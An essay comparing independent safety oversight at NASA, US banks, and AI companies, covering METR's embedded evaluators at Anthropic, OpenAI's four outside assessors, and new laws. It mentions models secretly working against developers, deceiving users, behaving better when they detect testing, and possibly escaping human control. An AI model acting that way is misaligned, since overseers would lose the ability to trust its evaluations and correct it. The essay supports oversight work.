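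NASA had to produce a detailed plan for these changes before the next flight, but did not have to complete them by then. It set up an Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists could run their own tests and analyses for any NASA program. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 pre-flight recommendations. When Discovery flew in July 2005, its fuel tank shed another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flying shuttles again to redesign the tank.

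The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Neither man appealed. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely.

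Scolese and O'Connor did not depend on the shuttle program for their jobs, so they could say no, and the public knew that they had. They had no veto, but NASA's leader now had to accept the risk openly, whereas before Columbia's last flight the warnings had never reached the top of the agency so clearly. The safe landing does not show that Griffin was right, since even a risky flight usually ends well.

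The Columbia investigation is strong evidence of how dependence on a program can weaken its safety staff, because the board could examine records and question the people involved. It is weaker evidence that independence prevents accidents, because the board studied one program after a disaster, and other programs may have funded safety in the same way without losing a crew.

### Risk officers at American banks

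Banks offer a larger sample. Traders and lenders earn money by taking risks, while a chief risk officer is supposed to keep those risks within limits. Ellul (2015) points out in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* that failures of risk management were among the main explanations for the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2010), Ellul and Yerramilli studied 74 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 2000 to 2008. They scored each one on the strength and independence of its risk management. The score rose if, for example, the chief risk officer was a senior executive, earned a salary close to the chief executive's, or worked with a board risk committee that met often. Pay was a sensible measure to include because it usually reflects how much influence the risk officer has.

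The 2013 Journal of Finance version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers 1995 to 2010. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and higher profits and stock returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, a measure of how badly a bank's shares do on their worst days. Over the full period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets in the next.

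The higher profits over the full period, from 1995 to 2010, suggest that strong risk officers did not generally leave shareholders worse off by stopping their banks from making money in good years. Results from the crisis alone would be weaker evidence, because caution naturally looks good in a crisis.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines at up to 372 American banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board of directors performed better in the crisis, as measured by stock returns and return on equity, than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as a larger share of independent directors, were mostly not associated with better performance.

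*Risk governance*, a later study of American bank holding companies, also supports the idea that the board matters. Banks whose boards set explicit limits on risk-taking performed better and had lower tail risk. However, the study examines what boards do, so it does not test whether the risk officer's reporting line makes a difference.

None of these studies can show that independence caused the better results. Banks largely chose how much power to give their risk officers, just as companies choose whether to have a central laboratory. A cautious chief executive might avoid risky mortgages and also promote the risk officer, and the bank would then do well in the crisis even if the risk officer had never changed a decision. Alternatively, banks that knew they were taking large risks might have hired stronger risk officers, which would make risk officers look less effective than they are.

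A law that forces unwilling banks to change would provide a better test. Rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 require the largest American banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, but the act also changed much else about banking. Ellul and Yerramilli also considered that some banks might appoint risk managers mainly to satisfy regulators and give them little power. A study that counted such appointments as strong risk management would probably find that risk management had little effect.

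Bank losses are also easier to measure than many of the harms that worry AI safety teams. A risk officer can compare a forecast with thousands of past loans. Nobody has a similar record of AI systems escaping human control, so an AI safety team often must ask executives to accept an expensive delay with much less evidence.

### METR at Anthropic

Some AI companies have begun to let in outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave company laptops, desks and access to internal systems to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to hold it to account but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of that information would help criminals or competitors.

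METR's staff work inside Anthropic but answer to METR, so Anthropic's managers do not set their goals or decide their promotions. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR is free to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The first major result came in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of Claude. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration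 to AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, perhaps because METR began the work in August, two months before Anthropic announced narrower categories for redaction. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other AI developers. That aim is reasonable for a report warning that AI is advancing too fast, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on points they cannot check.

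The assessment gave the public a better idea of what Anthropic believed. In August the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its best estimate there was just under two, and it acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An employee who had read both versions might have agreed but would have had trouble publishing that view.

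Critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

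Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair about where they sit, but less so about their power. A bank cannot remove its examiners because it dislikes their conclusions, and regulators can order the bank to change. Congress could get around some of the limits on METR by demanding the full assessment, as Mowshowitz (2026) recommends in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

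### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. In November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behavior or inner workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
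| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Goodfire's role is closer to a laboratory's than to a bank examiner's, because OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the role to contract work. Such work can make models safer, but a company with no interest in independent criticism would still have reason to buy it.

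The other three have more independence but less access than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact nonpublic information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI also had to approve the people Transluce sent.

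Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives it an unusual way to bypass the company's managers. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch, will receive the full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access or redactions. This resembles the arrangement at banks whose risk officer reports to the board.

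Restrictions on conversations may be harder to work around. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research can speak with freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Someone with a serious complaint about a manager might well decide not to approach the evaluators.

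Another gap is that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who is quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with other employees.

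Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that hackers could use, but less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users, since customers might want to know about that before the next release. However, OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions limit its conclusions.

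### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but legislators have begun to set rules for safety work inside AI companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains a chapter on the most serious risks. Companies that sign it agree to decide who oversees those risks, manages them and checks that the management works. They also agree to give these people appropriate money, staff, information and computing power. The chapter would have strengthened the requests for chips that OpenAI's Superalignment team had to make every quarter, although a company could still dispute how much is "appropriate".

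Under the code, companies are also supposed to give the staff who assess risks enough independence to reach unbiased conclusions, and must not punish people who report concerns. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. The code does not require any company to let its safety team veto a launch.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company cannot punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. They must update the person who made the report monthly and share the reports with their directors at least quarterly. A safety researcher can therefore get a warning to the board even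 if every manager in between wants to ignore it.

California does not require outside audits. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unlike METR, an auditor required by law will not depend on the company agreeing to an outside review. But if the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may still worry about losing a client.

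### The cost of independence

Independent teams often learn about problems late, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for merging its safety and research teams. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues for giving outside evaluators early access. Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. That would have been too late to catch the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before it sells them.

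Tests of a finished model can also mislead evaluators, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Evaluators therefore need records of what it did during training and ordinary work, not just a few files chosen by the company. If they don't know which records exist, they may not know what to ask for. Google's testers feared the same problem when they moved to the policy department.

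METR's work at Anthropic shows how long an outside review can take even with good access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. Anthropic had improved its models by then, so the warning was much less useful than it would have been in July.

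More access would help, but it would not give evaluators a reliable test to run. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behavior, but they may have trained their models to pass those tests. Cotra doubts that the field can develop sound standards if it has to rely on experts' private judgment. Secrecy therefore harms the field as well as the individual report, because other researchers cannot find mistakes in evidence they never see.

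A company can reduce the delay without giving up the independent reporting line. Kelly's branch laboratories put Bell Labs engineers in Western Electric's factories but kept them on the laboratory's staff. NASA could let safety engineers work beside the shuttle teams and pay them from headquarters. METR's staff at Anthropic already work this way, but only as long as Anthropic allows it.

Evaluators who share an office with developers for years may adopt the developers' assumptions or hope to be hired by them. Publishing the terms of access gives outsiders some protection against this. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for at OpenAI, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.
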